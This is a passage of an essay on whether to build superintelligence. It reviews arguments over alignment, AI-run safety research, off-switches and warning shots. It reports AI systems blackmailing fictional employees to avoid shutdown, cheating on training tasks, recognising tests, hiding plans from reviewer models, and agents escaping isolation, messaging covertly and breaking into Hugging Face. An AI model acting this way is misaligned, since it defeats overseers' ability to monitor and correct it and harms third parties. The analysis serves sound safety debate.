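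A recent experiment supports Amodei on this point. DeepTech reports that in August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude operated specialised models and research tools to design new proteins that bind to several targets. The specialised models did part of the work, but Claude, a general model, decided how to use them. It is hard to say whether the combination counts as narrow or general, and a law that allowed only narrow AI might forbid it.

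Claude is not a superintelligence, though. The experiment shows that general AI can be more useful than narrow AI alone, and a government could accept that while still forbidding AI that greatly exceeds the best humans. Amodei's account of the limits to research suggests that much of the benefit might come before AI reaches that level. As intelligence increases, progress depends more on experiments, data and trials, so each further increase should add less.

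Stopping there would be difficult because an AI that can plan experiments, invent methods and learn from the results in biology can probably do much the same in AI research, and so help to build its successor. Developers could restrict what such a system works on, but they couldn't easily make it very good at curing cancer without also making it capable of improving AI. There may be a safe stopping point between today's models and superintelligence, but nobody has shown where it is.

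Brain preservation is the only one of the three alternatives meant for people who will die during the wait. It aims to preserve a person's brain at death so that future medicine can restore the person to health. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI advanced enough to offer immortality could almost surely revive someone from an "appropriately preserved" brain.

They offer no evidence for this, and the qualification matters. Researchers have used chemicals and deep cooling to keep the fine structure of whole animal brains intact, but nobody has revived a person or any other mammal from a brain preserved in this way. Nobody knows whether the preserved structure contains all of a person's memories and character. If it doesn't, no amount of intelligence could recover what is missing. The brain also has to be in good condition at death, which excludes many accident victims and people in the later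 stages of dementia. An organisation then has to look after the brain for decades, and hardly anyone has signed up for this.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless claim that preservation gives better odds than a rogue superintelligence. That is true, but only because a rogue superintelligence would give no chance at all. Preservation should be compared with building superintelligence now without knowing whether it will go wrong. Take someone who would live to see the cures if companies build it now, but not if they wait. If companies build now, this person's chance is 1 − r, where r is the risk of extinction. If they wait, it is q(1 − s), where q is the probability that preservation and revival work and s is the lower risk of extinction after waiting. If r is 95% and s is 5%, preservation is the better bet as long as q is above about 5%. If r is 10% and s is zero, q has to be above 90%, and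 nothing known about brain preservation justifies that much confidence.

The alternatives therefore mean that humanity doesn't have to choose now, but if it waits, some people alive today will die who might otherwise have been saved. Waiting would also prolong humanity's exposure to the other global threats Bostrom mentions, though this may not add much risk. If those threats had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, a ten-year delay would add a risk of about 1%. Waiting would still make humanity safer if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that.

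### Who would benefit, and if what goes well?

A cure doesn't necessarily reach everyone who needs it. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and many people in poor countries still lack treatments that rich countries have had for decades. Amodei is less confident about ending this inequality than about inventing new medicines. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5–10 years, with a huge effort from governments and charities. Such efforts have precedents, notably the campaign that eliminated smallpox in the 1970s. Some inventions, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine, would also make distribution easier.

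Political power may be harder to share than medicine. Altman wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". But a company that had built a superintelligence would depend less on workers, customers and perhaps even governments, so it would have less reason to give its power away. Altman's essay presents wide access as a goal for society but gives no mechanism for achieving it.

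Both essays also assume that the AI does what people want. In *The Gentle Singularity*, solving alignment is the first step and wide access is the second. Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the world of *Machines of Loving Grace* as one "where the risks had been addressed". Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman writes as if everything will be fine, when by default it won't be. Whether or not Mowshowitz is too pessimistic, neither essay's description of success is evidence that success is likely.

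The comparison in the first section allows for this by multiplying V, the value of a superintelligence that turns out well, by 1 − r. But the promised benefits need two more deductions. Suppose ordinary research and lesser AI would eventually provide half of them anyway. Suppose also that, if humanity survives, there is a 60% chance that most people share in the benefits, and that otherwise the benefits to humanity are negligible. With a 10% risk of extinction, the expected gain is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 27% of the promised benefits, before subtracting the expected deaths from extinction.

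These numbers are only illustrative, and the benefit could still be enormous, because 27% of a world without disease is worth a great deal. But the same deductions apply to the number of lives lost to delay. Superintelligence would not save all of the 62 million people who die each year. How many it saved would depend on how soon the cures came, who received them and, above all, whether the developers had made the system safe.

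## Is superintelligence easy to make safe?

If superintelligence were easy to align, the case for waiting would lose most of its force. People who expect alignment to be easy give four quite different reasons:

1. The training that makes AI systems useful also gives them good values.
2. More intelligent minds are kinder.
3. AI systems will do the necessary safety research themselves.
4. People who build AI have learned more from real systems than theorists have from arguments, and what they have learned is less alarming.

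A person can hold one of these views without the others. Amodei, for example, trusts experience over theory but still calls misalignment a real risk and "not trivial to address".

### Does training give AI good values?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a well-known case for optimism in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their central comparison between training an AI and raising a child. Parents can't see or edit what happens in a child's brain and have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments, yet most children become fairly decent adults. Developers have far more control over an AI. They can read and change every number in it, choose everything it sees during training, and reset its memory to repeat an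 experiment as often as they like.

Belrose and Pope also think training would destroy an AI's secret plan to harm people. Developers train AI systems with gradient descent, a method that calculates how a tiny change to each number in the network would affect the system's score and adjusts all the numbers to raise that score. Any part of the network that works on a secret plan doesn't help raise the score, so gradient descent should gradually turn it into something more useful.

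MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, replies that this kind of training shapes behaviour, and that the same behaviour can come from very different goals. A trainer can teach a tiger not to attack, but the tiger learns only that certain actions bring certain results. It doesn't come to care whether the trainer lives, and it may still attack if it gets hungry enough.

Samuel Marks, now an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave a more precise example in a comment on Byrnes's post. Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Suppose people press a thumbs-up button whenever an answer makes them happy. An AI whose goal is to make people happy and an AI whose goal is to get the button pressed will give the same answers and get the same score. They will behave differently only when the second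 AI finds a way to get the button pressed without making anyone happy. A network might learn one goal more easily than the other, but Marks sees no good reason to assume it will be the right one.

The argument about secret plans has the same gap. A plan to behave well until there is a chance to take over would have almost no effect on the AI's performance in training. Belrose and Pope could answer that the plan still uses up part of the network, which gradient descent would put to better use. Nobody knows how strong this pressure would be in a superintelligence. MIRI points to an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training and the model kept them secret in later tests. Because the researchers planted the secret, the experiment shows that a hidden aim can get past testing, but not that one would arise by accident.

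MIRI's other main evidence is evolution. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, but it produced people who want sweet and fatty food, a desire that was a good guide to nutrition until the invention of junk food. Pope answers in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not reward them for caring about it, whereas AI systems encounter human values directly in their training. Marks agrees that evolution is a misleading comparison in many ways and that an AI should have little trouble imitating human value judgements.

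Pope's answer weakens the analogy, but it doesn't show that an AI that understands a value will also hold it. As MIRI notes, an AI can pass an ethics exam without having the values that the right answers express. RLHF also depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", and that its methods would therefore not work for superintelligence. Marks was very optimistic about models not much smarter than the smartest humans, and worried mainly about models far smarter than that.

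Full access to a model's numbers would settle the question of safety if researchers could read its goals from them. Byrnes thinks explaining why a language model answered "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work, whereas engineers could soon explain why an aircraft pitches to the left. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* calls this access a reason for hope, but says the slow progress of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, undermines that hope.

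In January 2026 Amodei expected more from interpretability. He compared it to opening a watch that keeps good time and finding the part that will soon break, and reported that Anthropic could identify tens of millions of concepts inside Claude. The company has begun to use such methods to improve its safeguards and to check new models for signs of deception or power-seeking before release. But Amodei describes interpretability as only one of several independent ways to seek safety, and claims only that it could "in principle" reveal why a model behaves as it does. Developers' access to the inside of their models has become useful since Belrose and Pope's essay, but not enough to confirm that a model has the goals they intended.

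Byrnes objects that Belrose and Pope draw their evidence from language models, while superintelligence might work differently, for example by continuing to learn from experience as a brain does. Belrose denies that this matters, as long as developers can still adjust the network directly. Byrnes also argues that people may not use an easy way to make AI safe even if one exists. Someone who badly wants to win a war or make a fortune may build an AI that pursues that goal relentlessly, and some people will build one just to see what happens.

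### Would a more intelligent AI be kinder?

People who expect kindness from superintelligence think that cruelty is largely a mistake. People have often treated others badly because they held false beliefs about them or failed to imagine what it was like to be the victim. If there are moral truths, a superintelligence should be able to discover them, much as AI has discovered mathematical proofs. It should also see how much everyone can gain from cooperation.

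A superintelligence could understand human values without being motivated to act on them. A good con artist understands the victim's hopes and fears and uses that understanding to steal. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, which constantly changes its tactics but always plays to win and never relents out of mercy or for any other reason. Stockfish has no concept of mercy, so it is a poor model of an AI that has read all of moral philosophy, but it does show that ability can grow enormously while the goal stays the same.

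Cooperation is also a weak reason, because it benefits parties most when they need each other. Marks suggests that humans learn to care about other humans partly because they grow up among people of similar ability. If AI systems learn the same way, they may come to care about other AI systems, since those would be their equals.

Even an AI that took morality seriously might reach conclusions that are terrible for people. Amodei imagines one deciding that it would be right to exterminate humanity because humans eat animals or have driven species to extinction. Anyone who expects superintelligence to be safe because intelligence leads to moral truth must also assume that this truth favours human survival and that the AI will make no serious mistakes in finding it.

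### Does experience beat theory?

Amodei wrote *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, partly to answer people who think disaster is inevitable. They argue that an AI trained on many kinds of task will learn to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them, and that it will carry this habit into the real world and eventually take control from people. Amodei considers this a vague argument that people have mistaken for proof. In his experience, neat theories about what AI will learn often turn out to be wrong, and people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often.

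In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this a mixture of "it's complicated" and an appeal to authority. He points out that nobody denies the complications. If years in the laboratory have taught Amodei why the predictions will fail in humanity's favour, Häggström argues, he should explain why.

Häggström is a little unfair, because Amodei does give one. The theory assumes an AI that pursues a single goal with complete consistency. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from human writing, and that later training seems mostly to select among them. But this finding is about present models, and Amodei himself writes that AI systems become more consistent as they take on longer tasks, which would make them more like the AI in the theory. Häggström is therefore right about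 the step that matters most for superintelligence, since Amodei doesn't explain why the personas would remain, or remain harmless, in a system far more capable than people.

The experience Amodei describes isn't especially reassuring either. In one experiment, Claude received training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and then deceived and undermined the company's employees. In another, it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees after learning that they were about to shut it down. Models from other leading companies often did the same.

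Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in its training tasks, but some of the tasks made cheating possible. Claude cheated, and then began to misbehave in other ways. Amodei's explanation is that Claude had come to see itself as a "bad person". Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the company find flaws in the tasks. With that instruction, cheating no longer implied that Claude was bad.

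That would have been hard to work out from first principles, which supports Amodei's preference for experiment. But Anthropic found the fix only after seeing the problem. Amodei thinks training probably contains a vast number of such traps, and that some may become obvious only when it is too late. He expects them to be especially likely as AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it will then have many new ways to act, including ways to hide what it is doing.

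Companies hope to catch these problems by testing models before release. Amodei warns that this is unreliable, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes detect that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it treated an evaluation as real use, it behaved worse.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a system is safe if a dangerous system can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system has dangerous goals, and that a system with good goals always passes its safety tests. If a dangerous system would pass only one time in ten, a pass reduces the chance of danger to about 2%. If it would pass nine times in ten because it recognises the tests, a pass reduces the chance only to 18%. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced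 models are becoming harder to oversee.

Companies can evidently get today's models to behave acceptably in most everyday situations, including many that nobody planned for. This is evidence against the idea that an AI trained on human writing must be ruthless from the start, and it suggests that AI systems of roughly human ability could be safe enough to be very useful.

Good behaviour by today's models is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because these models couldn't take over the world if they tried. MIRI compares relying on it to judging whether people would abuse great power by watching them play a board game when they know they are being observed. An AI that shares human values and one waiting for a chance to take over would both behave well until that chance came. If the second kind then succeeded, people might not be able to correct the mistake.

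This reply does make the pessimists' theory hard to test, because they can reconcile almost any good behaviour with it. That is a fair reason not to be certain of disaster, but not to think the risk is low. If we can't predict from theory or experience how a superintelligence would behave, someone who wants to build one soon needs another reason to be confident that it would be safe.

### Could AI do the safety research?

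The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that aligning advanced AI might take a lot of work in a short time, and that human researchers are few and slow, but AI systems could do the work instead. Belrose and Pope made a hopeful version of this argument in 2023, in which each generation of AI that people can control helps them control the next, up to very high levels of ability.

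In another comment on Byrnes's post, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that this works only if each generation really is aligned. If people merely prevent an AI from causing a catastrophe, it might work honestly on tasks they can check but turn against them on tasks they can't.

The best evidence that AI can do useful safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers had teams of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, try to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and checked the score before trying again. For each of the ten failures,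 the agents' top method improved the result on a test that the researchers had hidden from them. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the AI did better on all seven, overtaking the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea improved safety without damaging the model's general abilities. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* gives the result for deception, shown here as the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect score:

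| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Up to 48 hours per failure | Up to 8 hours per idea |
| Chance to test and revise | Yes, with roughly 150 scored attempts | None |
| Cost per hour | About $4 per agent | $150 per person |
| Deception gap closed | 85% | 20% |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was lopsided. The humans had to submit their ideas without trying them, and the AI's result is the best of many attempts, so it includes some luck. The study still shows that AI agents can make rapid, cheap progress on a safety problem when a computer can score each attempt.

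In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. This resembles a step in the chain of generations that Belrose and Pope describe, but a very small one, because the two models are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent pace.

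An earlier Anthropic project studied how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, which is closer to the problem superintelligence poses. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that their AI agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents closed 97% of the gap between weak supervision and training on the correct answers, for about $18,000. But the agents could measure their progress only because somebody already had the correct answers, which nobody will have when the strong model is a superintelligence working on problems no human can solve.

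Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work. They chose failures that existing tests could measure, but a future system's most dangerous failures may be new, or too rare for anyone to have written a test for them. Some may appear only in tasks that last for days, which would make each attempt slow and expensive.

AI does much worse at research when it has no score to aim for and must use judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to rate AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then rate the proposals again. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and rated one proposal at least two points out of five above the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig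 and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would have agreed in 77%. With so few pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

The human researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. If experts can hardly agree on which safety research is promising, it will be hard to train an AI to recognise it, and hard to tell whether an AI that disagrees with them is wrong.

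*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a related weakness across four research fields. Experts compared AI proposals with published human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely they were to succeed. In safety research, a plan that reads well but doesn't work could persuade a company that it has solved alignment.

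Some AI agents that do research also cheat. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted a method in the hope of a luckier score, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating affected the reported results, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying very hard to escape detection. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a case at the organisation Arcadia Impact in which a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice that an AI worker had spent part of its time gaming its score.

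Even AIs that do safety research honestly and competently might finish too late. Commenting on Byrnes's post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that AI would also speed up work on more dangerous systems. Greenblatt replied that alignment might take less work than building an AI nobody can control, but conceded that it might take as much work as 300 of the best safety researchers could do in 500 years. He was "somewhat optimistic" if developers could get a delay of one to three years at a critical point. On this view, the plan to have AI do the safety research is a reason to build AI of roughly human ability and then pause before going further.

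### Would an aligned superintelligence be safe?

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that humanity would be in great danger even if alignment succeeded and a superintelligence did exactly what its users wanted, because the fundamental problem is the power that superintelligence confers, whoever controls it.

Nielsen's reason is that deep knowledge of nature can nearly always be used for harm as well as good. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics but also helped produce nuclear weapons. The worst possibility is what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows whether one exists, but if it does, a superintelligence might find it centuries before people would have. A few people would want to use it. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse,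 and police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. Its attacks killed dozens, partly because the cult was not very competent. An obedient superintelligence would give a similar group the competence that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

A well-designed AI would refuse to help such a group. But Nielsen doesn't expect every AI to be designed that way, because armed forces, open-source developers and rival companies will disagree about what an AI should refuse to do. Safeguards can also be cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an open model to give far more help with dangerous biology cost only a few hundred dollars.

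More controversially, Nielsen thinks that much alignment research has made the danger worse. RLHF made chatbots polite enough to sell, which contributed to the success of ChatGPT and so to the race towards superintelligence. Nielsen objects that companies treat control as the whole of safety, and so bring dangerous capabilities closer while governments and other institutions fall behind. This isn't a recommendation that companies build AI they can't control.

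The comparison in the first section can take account of this. Let a be the probability that a superintelligence is misaligned and kills everyone, and m the probability that people destroy humanity with one that is aligned. The total risk is then

r = a + (1 − a)m.

If research reduces a to 1% but m is 10%, the total is still almost 11%. Nielsen gives no figure for m, and it could be far lower than 10%. A superintelligence would help defenders as well as attackers, for instance by designing vaccines quickly. The first group to have an aligned superintelligence might also stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, though that group would then have more power than any government has ever had.

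Nielsen's strongest counterargument to his own view comes from history. Someone in 5000 BCE who learned that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power might have predicted ruin, but people developed laws and governments that kept most of that power in check. They usually did so by letting a new technology go ahead and dealing with problems as they appeared. Nielsen expects this approach to work well for AI in the short term, but doubts it will keep working once a single problem could leave nobody able to deal with it.

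## Could humanity recover from a mistake?

People who accept that a superintelligence could go wrong may still favour building one if they expect humanity to recover, as it has from every disaster so far. In the comparison from the first section, they are splitting the risk in two. If r covers permanent loss of control as well as extinction, then

r = f × u,

where f is the probability of a serious failure and u is the share of serious failures that nobody can repair. Even a 30% chance of failure is only a 0.3% chance of ruin if people can repair 99 failures out of 100.

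People give four reasons for thinking u is small. Developers may find and fix errors as AI gradually improves. Operators may be able to switch off a bad system. Defensive AI may help society absorb the damage. If all of that fails, survivors may rebuild.

### Would developers find and fix the errors?

Aviation has one of the best records of learning from failure. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean. Investigators put the fuselage of another Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue. Manufacturers built stronger aircraft as a result, and flying is now one of the safest ways to travel. Soviet engineers also learned from the nuclear accident at Chernobyl, and modified the other reactors of the same design.

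But the first fix doesn't always work. The airline grounded its Comets after the first crash, made dozens of changes and resumed flights without knowing the cause. The second aircraft broke up about two weeks later.

OpenAI made a similar mistake before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that AI agents in training had found ways around the controls meant to isolate them, and were leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service. On 4 July their activity crashed the service. The security team closed one loophole, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, without realising what the agents had been using it for. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, mostly to look for answers to their test.

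In both cases, people could still learn from the second failure. Trial and error works as long as people notice a failure, find its cause and can still change the next design. A superintelligence able to overpower humanity, unlike a wrecked aircraft, could stop them from doing this. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of the "first critical try". People can make many attempts at aligning weaker systems, but they have to succeed the first time that failure would leave them unable to try again.

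This argument shows that aviation's good safety record is no reason to expect the critical try to succeed, because aviation became safe through crashes that society survived. It doesn't show that the critical try will fail.

### Could people switch it off?

Companies have already switched off AI systems that misbehaved. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Grok, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" for several hours in 2025 after an untested update. Its owner took it offline but soon put it back, and millions of people kept relying on it. OpenAI also stopped its test runs in July 2026 and locked away the model mainly responsible for the attack.

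An off-switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents getting online without permission in late May, about eight weeks before the company stopped the tests. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been a great improvement in July, but software can do a lot in half an hour. In 2012 a faulty program cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes while its staff tried to work out what was wrong.

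People also have to reach every copy of the system. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that future models might copy themselves to computer networks around the world. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to shut down such a system as an unanswered research question. For now, the largest models need so much specialised hardware that there are few places they could run undetected. This safeguard will weaken if capable models can run on cheaper machines.

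Switching off the cause doesn't always stop the harm, either. The reactors operating at Fukushima in 2011 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept producing heat, and three reactors melted down after the tsunami disabled the cooling. Similarly, a virus designed by an AI would keep spreading after the AI was gone. An off-switch also gives little protection against a superintelligence that behaves well until people can no longer switch it off.

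### Would society absorb the damage?

Narayanan and Kapoor put much of their trust in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Because nobody can predict which dangers of AI will materialise, they would rather prepare for many of them than try to prevent dangerous systems from existing. They recommend measures such as more technical expertise in government, better incident reporting, whistleblower protection and using AI to find software flaws before attackers do.

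Computer security gives this approach its best support. The computer scientist John Thickstun points out in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that people have attacked computers for as long as the internet has existed. The models that can carry out attacks can also help to analyse threats and build defences. The Hugging Face incident partly supports this. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm, so a potential victim noticed the problem before the developer did.

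Resilience works if the damage stays limited and the defenders get good tools in time. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal fits badly with their own forecast. If hospitals and power companies will take decades to adopt AI because they are cautious, they may be slow to adopt defensive AI too, while attackers needn't wait. The balance between attack and defence also varies between fields. A software company can send a fix to every customer overnight, but a vaccine has to be manufactured and administered while the disease spreads by itself.

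The defensive AI would also have to be loyal. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks, yet they divided up the work and adopted one another's aims. One doubted that it should attack a real company, then went ahead because another agent had posted "GO". But other agents called the attack unethical and refused to join in, and some sabotaged the transfer of private data. AI guards therefore wouldn't necessarily side with an AI intruder. Still, a defence that depends on them needs them to be reliable and strong enough to win, which means somebody must already have solved much of the alignment problem.

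### Would survivors rebuild?

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. The population took well over a century to recover, but states, universities and trade survived. Recovery from war can be much faster. Hiroshima regained its prewar population by the late 1950s, little more than a decade after an atomic bomb destroyed most of the city.

These examples make it plausible that humanity could recover even from a disaster that killed billions, including one in which people used AI to spread a disease. That affects the size of u, because many outcomes would not be permanent, even though they would be terrible for the people who died.

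Humanity can recover from a disaster only if some people survive and whatever caused it leaves them alone. The plague could not deliberately obstruct Europe's recovery, and the occupying powers helped Germany and Japan to rebuild. A superintelligence that had taken control would still be there afterwards. If it had the same reasons to harm the survivors as it had to harm everyone else, we could learn little about their prospects from the history of plagues and wars.

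### What if nothing ever goes visibly wrong?

All four reassurances concern an event that people can recognise as a failure. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), the researcher Mariami Tkeshelashvili describes loss of control as a "gradual erosion of human oversight" that has already begun.

It could happen through a series of reasonable decisions. A company lets AI make more of its choices because the AI makes them better and faster, and its rivals have to follow. Governments do the same with administration and defence. If AI did most of the work and fighting, companies and states would depend less on people, so elections might continue while those in power had less and less reason to respect the results.

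Nobody would have to be deceived or attacked, so there would be no incident to investigate. As a small example, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has grown rapidly without an accident to mark the change. The off-switch might still work, but using it could mean shutting down hospitals, payments and food deliveries.

A gradual loss of human influence would weaken people's means of correcting it, so they would have to set limits before they could point to any great harm. Slow change gives people time to object, and governments banned leaded petrol and the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer after the harm had built up for decades. But the people who campaigned for those bans could still vote, strike and sue effectively.

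### Do the failures of weaker systems teach enough?

The best reply to the "first critical try" argument is that many weaker systems will come before any AI that could overpower humanity, and developers will learn what to fix from those systems' failures. Engineers have succeeded at a first attempt after enough rehearsal. Before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, Apollo 10's crew had practised almost everything except the landing, descending to about 15 kilometres above the surface.

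OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face incident that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT made the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test. It also found that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI has since made such monitoring compulsory for its more capable models when they use tools in training or tests.

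It is less clear how far such lessons carry over. Apollo 11 faced the same lunar gravity as Apollo 10, but an AI that can overpower people has options that its weaker predecessors lacked. Monitoring written reasoning won't catch a system that can plan without writing its plans down. Developers may also have little time to learn if AI overtakes people as quickly as it did in Go. The AI Futures Project expects AI progress to be continuous but steep, and compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest.

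An illustration with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose that AI goes through ten generations, each with an independent 30% chance of a serious failure. What happens then depends on how many of those failures are irreparable:

| Share of failures that are irreparable | Humanity survives the first seven generations | Humanity survives all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every generation | 81% | 74% |
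| 1% in the first seven, 50% in the last three | 98% | 60% |
| The same, but the chance of failure falls to 10% in the last three | 98% | 84% |

In the first row, each generation has a 3% chance of ruin, so the chance of surviving all ten is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. In the second, it is 0.997⁷ × 0.85³, or about 60%.

The second row looks safer for most of the period. Over seven generations, people would see about two serious failures on average and would almost certainly recover from them. They could reasonably conclude that they were good at recovering, but their evidence would come from systems too weak to stop them from recovering.

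The third row supports the optimists because it shows how much people gain if they learn from early failures how to prevent later ones. The chance of failure would have to fall from 30% to about 18% in the last three generations just to bring overall survival back to 74%. Whether it falls that far depends partly on what people do after each failure.

### Do warning shots lead to action?

A warning shot is a serious but survivable AI accident that alerts people to a larger danger. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in TIME on 23 September, urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The earlier warning shots are almost certainly the incidents that came to light that summer. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and had already demanded a ban in June in *We Need an International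 Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious. After OpenAI disclosed its part, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside companies since April, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*. An outside supplier had wrongly given Claude internet access, so it had not broken out as OpenAI's models had. Moody (2026) describes two more cases in Techdirt. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities to manipulate people. OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated its administrator, and the company seems to have known about this for months before the public did.

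OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". It paused part of the training of its newest models, moved staff to safety work and isolated its tests more tightly. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Yet it released GPT-6 Astra in September. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. By December, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) found that companies had moved quickly to lock down their systems but their ability to detect a loss of control had not kept up.

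Politicians reacted within days. By 23 July, members of the US House of Representatives had proposed a "kill switch" law that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", which Altman declined to attend. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, but senators disagreed about whether slowing down would let China take the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

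In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). World leaders at the United Nations called for AI to develop at a more careful pace. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed this in a *Statement* (2026) but asked for practical solutions. In November, 26 members of the US House, seven of them Republicans, formed a group on AI safety (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). Still, none of the three major bills in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI had become law by 4 December (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

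The warning shots therefore led mostly to better security at the companies and to proposals elsewhere. One reason they didn't lead to more is that people drew different lessons from the same event. Soares took it as a warning "to not make them smarter". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Axios that it showed the need for openness and for "broad access to AI for every defender". Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blames OpenAI for failing to restrict its agents properly and journalists for repeating the industry's claims about how powerful they were. By OpenAI's own account, it had left out many of its usual safeguards, which supports part of this criticism. But poor restrictions don't explain away what the agents did once they were loose, and future developers may be careless too.

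Coxon's warning may have moved some senators more than the accident did. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a large part of why senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill.

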